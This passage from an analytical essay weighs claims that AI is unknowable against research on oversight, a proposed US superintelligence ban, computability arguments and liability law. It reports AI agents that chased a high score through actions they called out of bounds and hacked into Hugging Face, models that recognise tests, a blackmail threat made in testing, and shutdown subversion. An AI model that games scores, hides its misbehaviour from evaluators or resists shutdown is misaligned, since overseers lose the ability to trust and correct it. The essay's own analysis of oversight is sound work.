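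The book describes AI systems as "grown, not crafted". Engineers understand the training process but do not choose what it produces, much as Amodei said with his image of the trellis. Yudkowsky and Soares argue from this that training a system for a goal need not make it want that goal. Natural selection shaped humans only for passing on their genes, yet people use contraception and enjoy calorie-free sweeteners. Likewise, an AI system might behave well in training because its drives happen to produce good behaviour there, then pursue something else once it has more options.

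Training on human feedback becomes less reliable as systems get smarter, because it depends on raters who can tell a good answer from a bad one. A pharmacist can spot a wrong answer about warfarin, but if a system designs a drug using reasoning that no pharmacist can follow, raters can only reward what looks right, and training can then favour convincing answers that are wrong.

Burns and colleagues at OpenAI tested a small version of this problem in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023). They had a weak model, about as capable as GPT-2, label training examples, and trained the much stronger GPT-4 on those flawed labels. They measured how much of the strong model's advantage survived:

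recovered = (score with weak labels − weak model's score) / (score with correct labels − weak model's score)

Burns and colleagues trained GPT-4 on labels from GPT-2 and measured how much of the performance gap between the two models it recovered. If the weak model scores 60%, and the strong model scores 90% with correct labels and 84% with weak ones, the strong model has recovered 24 of 30 points, or 80%. With an adjusted training method, they got close to that figure on standard language tasks. They recovered far less when the task was to predict which chatbot answers people prefer, which is much closer to real feedback training. The strong model can evidently do better than its teacher, which counts against the claim that weaker overseers can achieve nothing, but it does not do so reliably. Burns and colleagues also warned that a future model might be better at copying its overseers' mistakes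 than GPT-4 was at copying GPT-2's.

The evidence for the first premise of the insufficiency argument is therefore good. Nobody can prove that a large model has no dangerous behaviour, models increasingly recognise tests, and monitors can learn less from the written reasoning of the newest models than from that of earlier ones. No method researchers have tried so far gives assurance about the safety of a system that understands the tests better than the testers do.

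### Does humanity get only one try?

The insufficiency argument also needs the premise that failure may be irreversible. If developers could always recover from failure, they could learn from accidents, as aircraft makers did. Yudkowsky and Soares compare the problem to launching a space probe, which engineers cannot call back for repair. Developers can experiment on systems too weak to escape human control, but their alignment method has to work on the first system strong enough to escape, and that system will differ from all the earlier ones.

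Clara Collier, the editor of Asterisk magazine, argues in *More Was Possible* (2025) that the "one try" picture depends on AI leaping from manageable to overwhelming in a short time. Yudkowsky used to argue for such a leap at length, but she thinks the book hardly defends it. If progress is gradual, people can learn from each of a series of increasingly dangerous systems. Max Harms, a researcher at MIRI, replied that the book does not need a sudden leap. Even with gradual progress, he argued, there is a first system that could win a conflict with humanity, and people cannot rehearse that situation safely.

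Harms is right that a first such system must exist, but this does not settle how much earlier experience helps. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), Paul Christiano, who founded the Alignment Research Center, accepted that people must get alignment right on the first critical try, but argued that they can still learn useful things from earlier failures. Surgeons have to succeed on their first real patient, but they practise on other things first. The value of practice depends on how closely it resembles the real case, and a gradual path brings the two closer without making them the same.

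Matthew Barnett and colleagues make a different complaint in *Unfalsifiable Stories of Doom* (2025). They say that Yudkowsky and Soares dismiss the fairly good behaviour of present models as irrelevant to superintelligence, so no observation made before the catastrophe could count against the theory. Barnett and his colleagues run Mechanize, a company that builds training material for AI agents and wants to automate work, so a ban would put it out of business. Their complaint is partly fair, because it is one-sided to treat misbehaving models as confirmation of a theory and well-behaved ones as irrelevant to it.

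But the theory does predict that training will instil in present systems the drives that produced high scores, and that these drives will override instructions when the two conflict. The July attack closely fits that prediction, since the agents pursued a high score through actions that some of them described as out of bounds. What happened next fits less well, because investigators worked out the agents' motive and OpenAI found that its ordinary instructions and software could cut the rate of such behaviour more than a hundredfold. Someone who knew neither theory would probably conclude that training produces unwanted drives fairly often and that developers can suppress most of them at present levels of ability.

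### What the Sanders-Casar bill would do

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a campaigning organisation, published its Statement on Superintelligence, whose signatories include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. According to the encyclopedia article *Superintelligence ban*, the statement calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that this will be done safely and controllably, and the public strongly supports it. This is the insufficiency argument, since it names the evidence that would end the ban.

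Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 23 September 2026. It contains three restrictions that people often treat as one.

The bill permanently bans superintelligence. Stan (2026), in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, summarises its two definitions as a system that beats human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks, or one able to plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. A one-page summary from earlier that month by Sanders and Casar, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, was broader, covering systems that "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks and those that someone could easily modify to do so. Some present models arguably come close to that definition.

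The bill would also pause work on advanced AI, which its section-by-section summary defines as systems trained with 10²⁵ or more operations. The European Union's AI Act uses the same threshold for presuming that a model poses systemic risk, and GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, is widely estimated to exceed it. The pause would thus apply to every leading developer until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence is fully staffed and has set clear rules. Companies would then need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI. They would also have to submit plans before development and get approval before deployment, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026).

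The third restriction concerns "superintelligence precursor characteristics". Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) quotes the bill's definition, which covers any characteristic that "could lead to" superintelligence and lists six, including the ability to automate or greatly accelerate AI research, to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, and to modify one's own functions. Nobody could develop, possess, fund or deploy a system that displays even one of them. Deliberate or reckless violations could lead to up to 20 years in prison.

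The sponsors mostly argue that alignment research is insufficient. In a press release that the Orlando Advocate reprinted, they call AI "a technology that nobody can fully predict or control", which is true because of the word "fully". According to the release, the new department would monitor models for dangerous capabilities and supervise the removal of some, such as subverting shutdown commands. It can do this only if tests find dangerous capabilities and training or other methods remove them, at least some of the time, so the bill depends on AI being at least partly knowable.

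In *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, his office's announcement of 3 September, Sen. Bernie Sanders said that he wanted to ban systems "that humanity cannot fully control". If full control means a guarantee against every failure, nobody fully controls a nuclear reactor or an aeroplane either. Admitting that we lack such control of AI today is modest, but a law requiring it would set a standard that no complex machine could pass. The text of the bill does not use that test for superintelligence, and relies on capabilities instead.

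### Where the bill and the argument come apart

The list of precursors requires more than present methods can achieve. Developers can lower the rate at which a model deceives people fairly well, as OpenAI did with its training against covert action. They cannot remove the *capacity* to deceive, because any model that can write fiction can write a false sentence. Filtering the training data may come closer to removing a capacity when the danger is specialised knowledge, as with biological weapons. If a rule treated both kinds of trait alike, the department could carry it out for some traits but not for deception. A limit on how often a model deceives people under stated test conditions would be easier to apply.

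Reason objects that the precursor clause would outlaw systems already in use. This objection is strong, because the sponsors' own release says that today's models can circumvent restrictions to hack into computers and can automate research to build smarter AI, and both abilities are on the clause's list. Taken literally, the clause would also cover the deceptive models that researchers deliberately train to test whether auditors can catch them, so a workable version would need an exception for safety research. Reason's other complaint, that the bill punishes systems for what they could do and not for harm they have done, is weaker. If a failure might be irreversible, a rule that applies only after harm comes too late, and laws on nuclear material also apply before harm occurs.

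The bill's time limits also fit the insufficiency argument poorly. Regardless of progress in alignment research, the pause on advanced AI ends once officials have hired staff and written rules, and the ban on superintelligence never ends. The Statement on Superintelligence avoids both problems by tying the end of its proposed ban to scientific consensus. The sponsors could reply that the department's approval process would take account of the evidence, and that Congress can repeal any law it passes. Even so, a law based directly on the insufficiency of present methods would specify what sufficient methods would look like.

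Some of the bill's supporters inside AI companies also hold conditional views. In Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026), Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, said that superintelligence "could either go extremely right or extremely wrong". Swante Scholz, an engineer at Google DeepMind, endorsed a ban "for the foreseeable future". He expects an existential catastrophe on the current path, which leaves open that a different path could avoid one.

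The bill, now numbered S. 5493, has little chance of passing in its present form. Republicans control Congress, and President Trump has promised to encourage superintelligence. Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence* reports that the sponsors wanted it to be a priority for Democrats if they won back both chambers in November. The bill will lapse if it has not passed when this Congress ends in early January 2027. Casar has already moved to a narrower idea, a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement, in which AI designs better AI, which then designs better AI again. He proposed it in an interview released on 11 November and suggested that some Republicans might support it.

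The narrower bill would fit the insufficiency argument better in one respect. Collier's objection was that humanity gets only one try if AI leaps ahead suddenly, and recursive self-improvement is the main way such a leap could happen. A law that prevented the leap would give people more time to learn from weaker systems. It would also address something people can partly measure. METR, which helped investigate the July attack, estimated in November that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had from March 2024 to October 2025, and attributed most of the acceleration to the use of AI in research. But the existing bill mentions recursive self-improvement once and, as Reason points out, does not define it. Drafters would have to decide how much help from AI counts, since engineers at every leading company already write code with it.

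### Yampolskiy's case that control is impossible

Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, argues in *AI: Unexplainable, Unpredictable, Uncontrollable* (2024) that it is impossible to fully explain, predict or control advanced AI. The book collects several arguments he had published separately.

He argues that a complete account of an advanced system's decision would be too complex for a person to follow, and that any account simple enough to follow must leave something out. This is true, and close to what Demichelis says about complete explanations, but the same limit applies to explanations of anything complicated. When doctors explain a fever, they leave out nearly everything that happens in the patient's cells, and they can still use the explanation to decide what to do.

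Yampolskiy argues by contradiction that nobody can predict every decision of a system smarter than any human. A person who could do so would find every brilliant solution the system found, and so would be as smart as the system. The proof works, but it only rules out predicting *every* decision. A beginner who cannot name a chess program's next move can still predict that it will win, and that it will not move a bishop like a knight, because the software around it forbids illegal moves. Safety depends on predictions about what a system will never do, and people can sometimes make these without matching the system's intelligence.

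Yampolskiy distinguishes four kinds of control, using the example of a passenger who tells a self-driving car to stop. Under explicit control, the car stops at once, in the middle of the motorway. Under implicit control, it waits until it can stop safely. Under aligned control, it guesses that the passenger needs a toilet and drives to a service station. Under delegated control, it acts on its own judgment of what is good for the passenger, without waiting for orders. As control moves from explicit to delegated, the car becomes more helpful and the passenger decides less. He concludes that no arrangement gives people both safety and full control.

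The trade-off is real, but people accept it whenever they hire a lawyer or board a train. It would justify a ban only if every point between the extremes were unacceptable, and showing that would require evidence about particular systems. Yampolskiy also poses a paradox in which a perfectly obedient AI is ordered to "disobey" and fails whatever it does. This shows that no agent, human or AI, can carry out a contradictory order, but it has no bearing on whether an AI will carry out an order to shut down.

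His most persuasive point is about the burden of proof. He says that nobody has shown that the problem of controlling a superintelligence can be solved, and that companies are spending enormous sums on the assumption that it can. He is right that no such proof exists, but its absence doesn't prove that control is impossible, so this part of his case belongs to the insufficiency argument. A legislator could also use it with less risk of embarrassment than the rest of his case.

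Yampolskiy's claims are also in some tension with each other. He has put the chance that superintelligence will eventually destroy humanity close to 100%, a confident prediction about systems he calls unpredictable. He can answer that good outcomes are a tiny fraction of the possible ones, so an uncontrolled process will almost surely miss them. That answer treats the result of training as something like a random draw, but the experiments on feedback training show that it is far from random, though imprecise.

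### The appeal to undecidability

Writers who think AI safety is impossible often cite mathematics, particularly Rice's theorem, which the logician Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953. Rice proved that no general procedure can correctly decide, for every possible program, whether the program's behaviour has a given property, unless that property is true of all programs or of none.

The reasoning starts from a result of Alan Turing's in 1936, that no procedure can decide for every program whether it will eventually finish or run forever. Alfonseca and colleagues applied it to AI in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (2021). In simplified form, the argument has three steps:

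- Suppose that somebody has a perfect checker, which takes any program and correctly reports whether it will ever harm people.
- Take any program T, and build a new program that runs T first and harms people as soon as T finishes.
- The new program is harmful exactly when T finishes, so the checker's verdict reveals whether T finishes. Turing showed that nothing can reveal this for every T, so the perfect checker cannot exist.

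The undecidability proof is correct, and it applies to all software. For example, nobody can write a perfect checker for spreadsheets either. If undecidability justified banning AI, it would also justify banning computers.

Rice's theorem says that no single procedure works for every program, but engineers can still prove things about particular programs, especially ones they wrote with proof in mind. For instance, they have proved that the core of an operating system called seL4 does what its specification says. A checker can also reject every program it cannot show to be safe. The Linux operating system does this with certain small programs before running them, and it rejects some harmless ones as a result. Rice's theorem permits this because the checker need not be right about the programs it rejects. In *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*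 (2025), Melo and colleagues accept that no procedure can decide whether an arbitrary model is aligned. They propose building models from parts with proven properties, with a guarantee that the models stop.

Rice's theorem does not even apply to a fixed language model with a limit on the length of its input. Programs can be undecidable because they may run for an unlimited time with unlimited memory. A fixed model does the same number of multiplications for each word, and there are only finitely many inputs. With 50,000 possible tokens (the words and word fragments that a model reads) in each of 1,000 positions, the number of inputs is

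50,000¹⁰⁰⁰ = 10^(1000 × log₁₀ 50,000) ≈ 10^(1000 × 4.699) ≈ 10⁴⁶⁹⁹

The model computes a definite list of probabilities for each of these inputs. Any precisely stated property of the model is therefore decidable, because someone could in principle run all the inputs, record the results in a table, and check the property against it.

In practice, the table is too large to check in full. A computer that checked 10¹⁸ inputs a second since the beginning of the universe would have got through fewer than 10³⁶. Sampling the inputs gives only statistical limits, as with the 10,000 questions about drug interactions. Logic does not rule out other methods, and engineers have found ways to verify small networks by reasoning about whole regions of inputs at once. In *Reluplex* (2017), Katz and colleagues did this for networks of 300 units each, from an experimental system that helps drones avoid collisions.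 They proved that some safety properties held for every input in a given range, and found inputs that violated others. They also showed that the general problem is NP-complete, which in practice means that the work can grow exponentially with the size of the network.

Frontier models are many millions of times larger than the drone networks, and they lack a precise statement of what counts as safe. A computer can check the drone rule "never advise a turn towards the other aircraft" because it can be written as a formula, but nobody has written a formula for "never give dangerous medical advice".

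### Agents with memory and tools

The finite table describes a model that reads a text and responds. Developers increasingly deploy agents, which write notes to themselves, run programs and act over many steps. This changes the argument in several ways.

An agent that can store and reread unlimited data and run any code it writes is a general-purpose computer, so Rice's theorem applies to it. Strictly speaking, the theorem does not apply to real machines, because their memory is finite. But an agent with one gigabyte of storage has about 10 to the power of 2.4 billion possible memory states, far more than the number of entries in the table for the fixed model. For most purposes it is reasonable to treat agents as undecidable.

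Narrower questions become decidable when they have a time limit. Engineers can find out whether an agent will send a payment within its next 10,000 steps, in one fully specified environment, by running it. Outside a simulation, the environment includes other people and other agents, and nobody can specify it fully. If an agent retrains itself or builds a successor, the model also changes, so earlier tests no longer describe the system in use. This is a better reason to worry about recursive self-improvement than anything in computability theory.

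Engineers can respond by limiting what the agent can do. If a bank's software refuses any payment that a person hasn't approved, engineers don't need to prove that the agent will never try to send one. The approval program can be short enough to verify even when the agent is too large for that. But the surrounding software is usually large and flawed too, and a capable agent may find a flaw before the engineers do, as the agents did in July. How well these limits work depends on the agent's skill and the software's quality, not on a mathematical principle.

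### Why "unknowable" does not fit a conditional ban

People who want to stop AI development until it is safe need some way to recognise that it has become safe. Suppose that a legislator starts with even odds that a system is safe, and that the system passes a test. The new odds are

odds after = odds before × P(pass if safe) / P(pass if unsafe)

If safe systems always pass a test and unsafe ones pass 20% of the time, a pass raises the chance that a system is safe from 50% to 83%. If unsafe systems recognise nine tests in ten and so pass 90% of the time, a pass raises that chance only to about 53%. Repeating the test adds less than one would hope, because a system that recognised the first test will probably recognise the next. These figures illustrate the argument from insufficiency, which is that the evidence is weak. Tests that unsafe systems cannot recognise would provide stronger evidence.

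If AI is unknowable, safe and unsafe systems pass every test equally often, so a 50% chance that a system is safe stays at 50% whatever researchers find. Scientists could then never have good grounds for the consensus the Statement requires, that development will be safe and controllable. A ban "until" that consensus would be permanent, though its supporters have described it as temporary.

The same reasoning also rules out the evidence of danger. If tests provide no information about AI systems, then a model's blackmail threat in a test is not evidence that it is dangerous. Calling a system dangerous is a claim to know something about it. A campaigner who says that nobody can know what AI will do cannot consistently cite the attack on Hugging Face as evidence of what it will do.

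A defender of the strong claim can respond in two consistent ways. The first is to openly support a permanent ban, on the ground that when extinction is at stake, ignorance alone is reason enough not to build advanced AI. This requires an argument, based on something other than observing AI systems, that the danger is likely enough to take seriously. The second is to say that only neural networks are unknowable, and that the ban could end if someone built an intelligent system of a more transparent kind. This is close to the view of Yudkowsky and Soares, who object to present techniques in particular. But it implies that interpretability research on neural networks could never help lift the ban, which is hard to believe given the results in earlier sections.

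British campaigners have also used the stronger language. The law firm Pinsent Masons quotes a supporter of a UK ban who called superintelligence "a force so uncontrollable" that developing it within the country would endanger national security. This is arguable as a description of what might happen with present methods, but the claim that superintelligence must be uncontrollable would need the proof that Yampolskiy does not have.

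### What a ban would cost, and what it would buy

Even if both premises of the insufficiency argument are true, a ban is justified only if its benefits outweigh its harms. The think tank ITIF (2026) responded to the sponsors' announcement by saying that banning advances in AI would be "a profound mistake", because more capable systems could speed up medical research, raise productivity and lower costs for families. Casar's comments address part of this objection. According to Roll Call, he said that the bill would not pause all AI systems and that he was excited about medical breakthroughs. The pause would still cover the next generation of the general-purpose models that ITIF has in mind.

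Whether a pause is worthwhile depends on how much it would reduce the risk of human extinction. About 60 million people die each year, so even if advanced AI would one day prevent every one of those deaths, a year's delay would lead to at most about 60 million avoidable deaths. With about 8 billion people alive, a year's delay would save the same number of lives on average if it cut the risk of extinction by three-quarters of a percentage point. On these rough assumptions, the pause is worthwhile if it reduces the risk by more than that. The assumptions are extreme ones that favour the opponents of a pause, and they leave out future generations. ITIF weighs the benefits in its statement without considering such a risk, and the sponsors do not estimate how far their pause would reduce it.

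How much a pause reduces the risk depends on how people use the time. If alignment researchers make progress during a pause, the next systems will be safer than they would have been. If the problem is unsolvable, a temporary pause only postpones the danger, and only a permanent ban would help. Opponents sometimes add that researchers need the most advanced models to study the most advanced problems. They have a point, because evaluation awareness and hard-to-monitor reasoning became prominent only as models improved. But researchers understand so little about existing models that they would still have years of work to do.

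A national ban also does less if other countries keep developing advanced AI. The sponsors would direct the United States to seek international agreements and use export controls, and Casar acknowledged that some critics oppose a mandatory domestic pause without such an agreement. Yudkowsky and Soares accept the point and propose an unusually strict treaty, under which nobody could own more than the equivalent of eight of the best AI chips of 2024 without international monitoring. Inspectors can count chips without understanding neural networks, so a limit on computing power is one of the few controls that would still work if AI really were unknowable.

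Brendan Steinhauser, who heads the campaign group Alliance for Secure AI, told Roll Call that Sanders and Casar deserved credit for taking superintelligence seriously, but that "a more measured approach is necessary". Someone can accept that present methods are insufficient and still prefer rules short of a ban, if those rules would catch a dangerous system before it did something irreversible. Supporters of a ban doubt that any rules could do this, because the rules would rely on the same tests that a sufficiently capable system might see through.

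## Does opacity excuse AI developers from liability?

Unlike a ban, liability lets companies build a system but makes them pay if it hurts someone. The usual objection is that it is unfair to make a company pay for harm that nobody could have foreseen, and that nobody can foresee what a system will do when even its makers cannot explain it. Legal scholars developed this argument in detail, mostly because they feared that injured people would not be compensated.

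### What an injured person has to prove

Suppose the man who took ibuprofen with his warfarin sues the chatbot's maker in an American court. He would probably claim negligence, which means a failure to take reasonable care. He would have to prove:

- that the company owed reasonable care to people like him (duty);
- that it did not take that care (breach);
- that he would have escaped injury if it had (factual causation);
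- that the injury is closely enough connected to the carelessness for it to be fair to make the company pay (proximate causation);
- that he suffered real harm.

A harm is foreseeable if a reasonable person could have anticipated that kind of harm. *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable* (Abungu, 2026) reviews American negligence law and explains that foreseeability matters for duty, breach and proximate causation. In most states, judges consider it when they decide whether a duty exists, though Arizona and Wisconsin have dropped it at that stage. Juries usually consider it for breach and proximate causation. They ask what the company knew or should have known at the time, so a company cannot improve its position by declining to test its product.

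In the best-known American case on the foreseeability requirement, New York's highest court ruled in 1928 against Helen Palsgraf, who had been injured in an explosion on a railway platform. A guard had accidentally caused a package to fall, and it turned out to contain fireworks. The railway owed her no duty because nobody could have expected the guard's mistake to hurt a bystander some distance away.

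The man could also claim that the chatbot was a defective product. Product liability is partly strict, which means a defendant can be responsible for harm without proof that it was careless. If a bottle of soda explodes because something went wrong in the factory, the manufacturer pays however careful it was. When the complaint is about a product's design, though, many courts ask whether a reasonable alternative design would have made it safer, which is close to asking whether the manufacturer was negligent.

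### The argument that opacity defeats these tests

The lawyer Yavar Bathaee made the most sweeping version of the argument in *The Artificial Intelligence Black Box and the Failure of Intent and Causation* (2018). He wrote that an AI system may find a pattern that no person could see, reach a counter-intuitive solution or act faster than any human, so its creator may be unable to foresee what it will do. Proximate causation depends on what a reasonable person could have foreseen, and he argued that if the creator could not foresee the result, a reasonable person could not either. He pointed to flash crashes, in which trading algorithms had moved financial markets in ways that were very hard to predict.

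Bathaee thought opacity would also defeat laws that depend on a company's reasons for acting. In one of his examples, a dominant software company uses AI to remove poorly performing features from a product, and the AI removes one that a competitor relies on. If nobody can tell why the AI chose that feature, a court may be unable to tell whether the company meant to improve its software or hurt its competitor.

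*Negligence and AI's Human Users* (Selbst, 2020) makes a narrower argument about people who use AI tools, such as doctors. Many medical tools are useful because they find patterns that doctors miss. When such a tool recommends an unusual treatment, the doctor may have no sound basis for overruling it. In that case, she is not careless if she follows the recommendation and it turns out to be wrong, so the patient cannot recover money from her. Making her pay anyway would turn negligence into strict liability.

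Selbst acknowledged that more transparent tools sometimes help. In one study he describes, researchers built an interpretable model and found that it predicted a lower risk of death from pneumonia for patients with asthma. That made no medical sense, and probably reflected the faster treatment those patients received. Doctors could spot the problem because it clashed with what they already knew about breathing. If the model had linked pneumonia to skin cancer instead, they would not have known whether it was a mistake.

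Selbst's argument is persuasive for the doctor but doesn't carry over easily to the developer. The doctor sees one recommendation for one patient, while the developer can run the tool on thousands of past cases and count its errors. Selbst did not claim otherwise, and noted that product liability already deals with products their makers do not completely understand, especially drugs.

### The kind of harm and the exact path to it

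Bathaee infers that nobody can foresee what harm an AI system will do because nobody can foresee how it will decide. These are different claims, and negligence law is mainly concerned with the first. Abungu illustrates this with two friends who get equally drunk and drive home. One hits a mailbox and the other kills two teenagers. They are equally negligent because each exposed other people to the same range of dangers. Breach depends on the risk they created, and neither driver has to have foreseen the particular street or victims.

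In the warfarin patient's case, the foreseeable harm is that someone follows bad advice about medicines and gets hurt. The chatbot's maker did not need to foresee his exact question or how the network would turn it into a wrong answer.

Selbst largely agreed about kinds of harm. AlphaGo's surprising move against Lee Sedol was still a move in a game of Go, and a faulty diagnostic tool will likewise cause the injuries that follow from a wrong diagnosis. He expected this to hold as long as AI products had a single purpose, as he thought they all did in 2020. He wrote that if a system could do almost anything, its developer's knowledge of this might paradoxically widen the range of foreseeable harm.

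Today's AI agents are much closer to that case, since one agent can browse the web, write code and send messages. It might do too many kinds of harm to list, and a developer could argue that "it might do something bad" is too vague to count as foresight. That argument is weakest when the developer has tested for the relevant ability. OpenAI did not foresee how its agents would reach Hugging Face, but it was testing how well they could hack.

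According to Abungu, a claim can still fail at proximate causation if the harm came about through an unexpected chain of events. But in two of the older cases he cites, courts held that injuries were foreseeable despite very odd chains of events. In one, a collision sent a railway engine round a circular track until it struck a passenger in a second crash. In the other, a taxi hit a building and loosened a stone, which fell and killed a bystander when workers moved the taxi.

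Courts in some states, including New York, examine foreseeability case by case when they decide whether a duty exists, and may dismiss a claim before a jury hears it. Abungu also proposes that these courts accept physical injury by autonomous agents, through misalignment, malfunction or misuse, as a generally foreseeable category of harm. Juries would still decide breach and proximate causation on the facts. No court has to follow this proposal, and it covers only personal injuries caused by highly autonomous agents.

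He justifies it by arguing that developers are responsible for the opacity, since they could have used simpler, more transparent models, such as decision trees, but chose large neural networks because they perform better. This is true of credit scoring, but no decision tree can hold a conversation, so for chatbots the argument, like Kroll's, becomes an objection to building general-purpose models at all. A more modest claim is easier to defend, which is that a company that knowingly sells something it cannot fully explain has accepted a risk and should not be able to use that opacity to pass the risk on to strangers.

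Kim (2023), a researcher at the Max Planck Institute for Innovation and Competition in Munich, reaches a similar conclusion in *Artificial Intelligence Should Not Become a “Black Hole” for Human Agency*. She argues that people should speak of "AI-mediated" harm and stop saying that AI causes harm by itself, because people choose the training data, the objective and the setting in which a system runs. Many people in different organisations make these choices, so a court may struggle to divide the responsibility. Calling the system autonomous hides their role and can lead legislators to underestimate how much harm people could prevent. Kim goes too far when she describes the relationship between a system's inputs and outputs as known and deterministic, since engineers know only the arithmetic, but her point about human choices doesn't depend on that claim.

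Herbosch (2025), in *Liability for AI Agents*, objects to treating AI as legally exceptional. He argues that, economically, AI resembles other complicated products, and that courts already know how to judge whether a product's maker took reasonable care. They can ask how well the system does its intended job, how much the developer tested it, and whether the developer told customers about its limits. He finds the argument from unpredictability "less convincing" for current systems.

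Herbosch acknowledges that measuring performance isn't simple. A tool that reads medical scans can miss a tumour or raise a false alarm. A missed tumour is usually worse, but a tool that constantly raises false alarms is useless. Testing also has to stop once further tests would cost more than they are worth. A chatbot has no single intended job, so a court would probably have to examine what the developer did about the particular use that went wrong, such as drug advice.

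### A safeguard that costs $2 million

In 1947 the American judge Learned Hand proposed a way to decide whether someone had been careless, in a case about a barge that broke loose from its mooring while nobody was on board. A person is careless if they leave out a precaution when

B < P × L

B is the burden, or cost, of the precaution, P is the probability of the harm without it, and L is the size of the loss. If the precaution only reduces the probability, P is the size of the reduction.

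Imagine a company whose AI agents manage computer systems for hospitals. It thinks there is a 2% chance each year that an agent will shut down a large hospital network, at a cost of $500 million. For $2 million a year, it could require a person to approve the most dangerous actions, which would cut the chance to 1%. The average yearly saving is

(0.02 − 0.01) × $500 million = $5 million

That is more than the $2 million cost, so leaving out the safeguard is careless. The calculation doesn't involve the model's weights or require anyone to explain why an agent might shut down a network.

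The company doesn't need precise figures either. The safeguard pays for itself if it cuts the yearly chance by more than 0.4 percentage points ($2 million ÷ $500 million). Even if the company thought the safeguard had only a 50% chance of working, the expected saving would be $2.5 million, still more than the $2 million cost.

But uncertainty about P can change the answer. If the true figures were 0.02% without the safeguard and 0.01% with it, the safeguard would save only $50,000 a year and the company could reasonably omit it. The frequency of an event that has never happened can't be calculated from past cases, so expert witnesses would have to argue from tests, near misses and accidents at other companies. Limited knowledge of AI therefore leads to a dispute over numbers, which courts handle all the time, and doesn't automatically decide the case for either side.

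Some scholars also think the formula requires too little precaution. Abungu cites Gregory Keating, who argues that physical injury is worse than an equal financial loss because it damages a person's ability to run their own life. On that view, a company may have to take precautions that cost somewhat more than the harm they prevent.

Opacity gives a careless company more help with factual causation. Suppose the company left out the safeguard, an agent shut down the network, and nobody can tell how. The hospital has to show that the safeguard would have prevented the shutdown. If the safeguard prevents half of such events and causes none, the chance that it would have prevented this one is

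(0.02 − 0.01) / 0.02 = 50%

American civil courts usually require a claimant to show that something is more likely than not, meaning a chance above 50%. On these figures alone, the hospital could prove that the company was careless and still lose. If the safeguard cut the yearly chance to 0.9%, the result would be 55%, and the hospital could win.

Better evidence can settle the matter. If logs show that the agent carried out an action the safeguard would have sent to a person for approval, the hospital no longer needs to rely on the average. Investigators reconstructed much of the attack on Hugging Face from similar records.

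Courts have some older solutions for missing records. Herbosch points out that medical patients face the same problem, because nobody can be sure that a different treatment would have cured them. Some American states compensate such patients for the lost chance of a cure. Abungu cites cases in which judges made the defendant disprove causation because its own conduct had left the claimant without evidence. In one of them, a California case from 1970, a father and son drowned in a motel pool that should have had a lifeguard. A lifeguard might have saved them, and would also have been a witness. A developer that keeps no logs similarly leaves claimants without evidence.

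### What companies have argued in court

The best-known lawsuits over chatbots contain no example of a company escaping liability because its model was unknowable.

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), Air Canada's chatbot wrongly told a grieving customer that he could apply for a discounted fare after his trip. The airline argued before a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia that it was not responsible for what the chatbot had told him. The tribunal member called it "remarkable" to suggest that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. He found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make sure the chatbot was accurate, and ordered it to pay about 800 Canadian dollars. Air Canada argued about who was responsible and offered no evidence about how the chatbot worked.

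In May 2025 a Georgia court ruled for OpenAI without a trial in *Walters v. OpenAI*. ChatGPT had falsely told a journalist that Mark Walters, an American radio host, was accused of embezzling money from a gun-rights organisation. The court found that the journalist had not believed the statement, that Walters could not show it had harmed him, and that OpenAI had warned users that ChatGPT could be wrong. OpenAI relied on having told people to expect errors, which is nearly the opposite of pleading unpredictability. The court also rejected the idea that releasing a model known to make mistakes is careless in itself, so harm can be foreseeable even when a company has taken reasonable care.

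Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, which makes the companion chatbot Character.AI, after her 14-year-old son died by suicide. According to The Legal 500's *New Jersey Bill Would Treat AI Chatbots As Products* (2026), the company argued that the chatbot was a service, not a product, and that its output was protected speech. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida refused to dismiss the product liability claims on the ground that the chatbot was a service, and declined at that stage to hold that its output was protected speech. The parties settled in January 2026, so no jury considered what the company could have foreseen.

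Similar claims against OpenAI are pending together in a San Francisco court. In one suit, the parents of 16-year-old Adam Raine blame ChatGPT for his suicide. OpenAI answered in November 2025 that, if ChatGPT had played any part in his death, the causes included his own "misuse" and "unforeseeable use" of it. Of all these arguments, this comes closest to a plea of unforeseeability, but it concerns what the *user* did. The parents allege that OpenAI's own systems had flagged hundreds of their son's messages for mentions of self-harm.

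So far, scholars seem to have feared the unpredictability defence more than companies have used it, though that conclusion rests on a few prominent cases. Defendants often list every possible defence in their early filings, and many suits settle before a judge rules on any of them, so a company may well have pleaded unpredictability without attracting attention. Companies probably also see that telling a jury nobody could know what the product would do invites the question of why they sold it.

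AI agents may test developers' liability more severely than chatbots have. Eastland (2026) reports in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* that few precedents establish whether the developer or the user pays when an agent does damage, or how careful developers have to be.

### How European law treats complexity

The European Union has treated the difficulty of explaining AI as a reason to help claimants. Its Directive 2024/2853 on defective products expressly covers software, including AI, and applies to products put on the market after 9 December 2026. A claimant must prove that the product was defective, that they suffered damage, and that the defect caused it, but not that anyone was careless.

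The directive also makes claims easier to prove. A court can order a company to disclose evidence, and must presume that the product was defective if the company refuses. If technical or scientific complexity still makes a claim excessively difficult to prove, the court must presume the defect, the causal link or both, provided the claimant shows that they are likely. The directive's introductory text gives the example of a claimant having to explain the inner workings of an AI system. The company can then try to disprove what the court has presumed. The warfarin patient would not have to explain the network, which Bathaee thought impossible.

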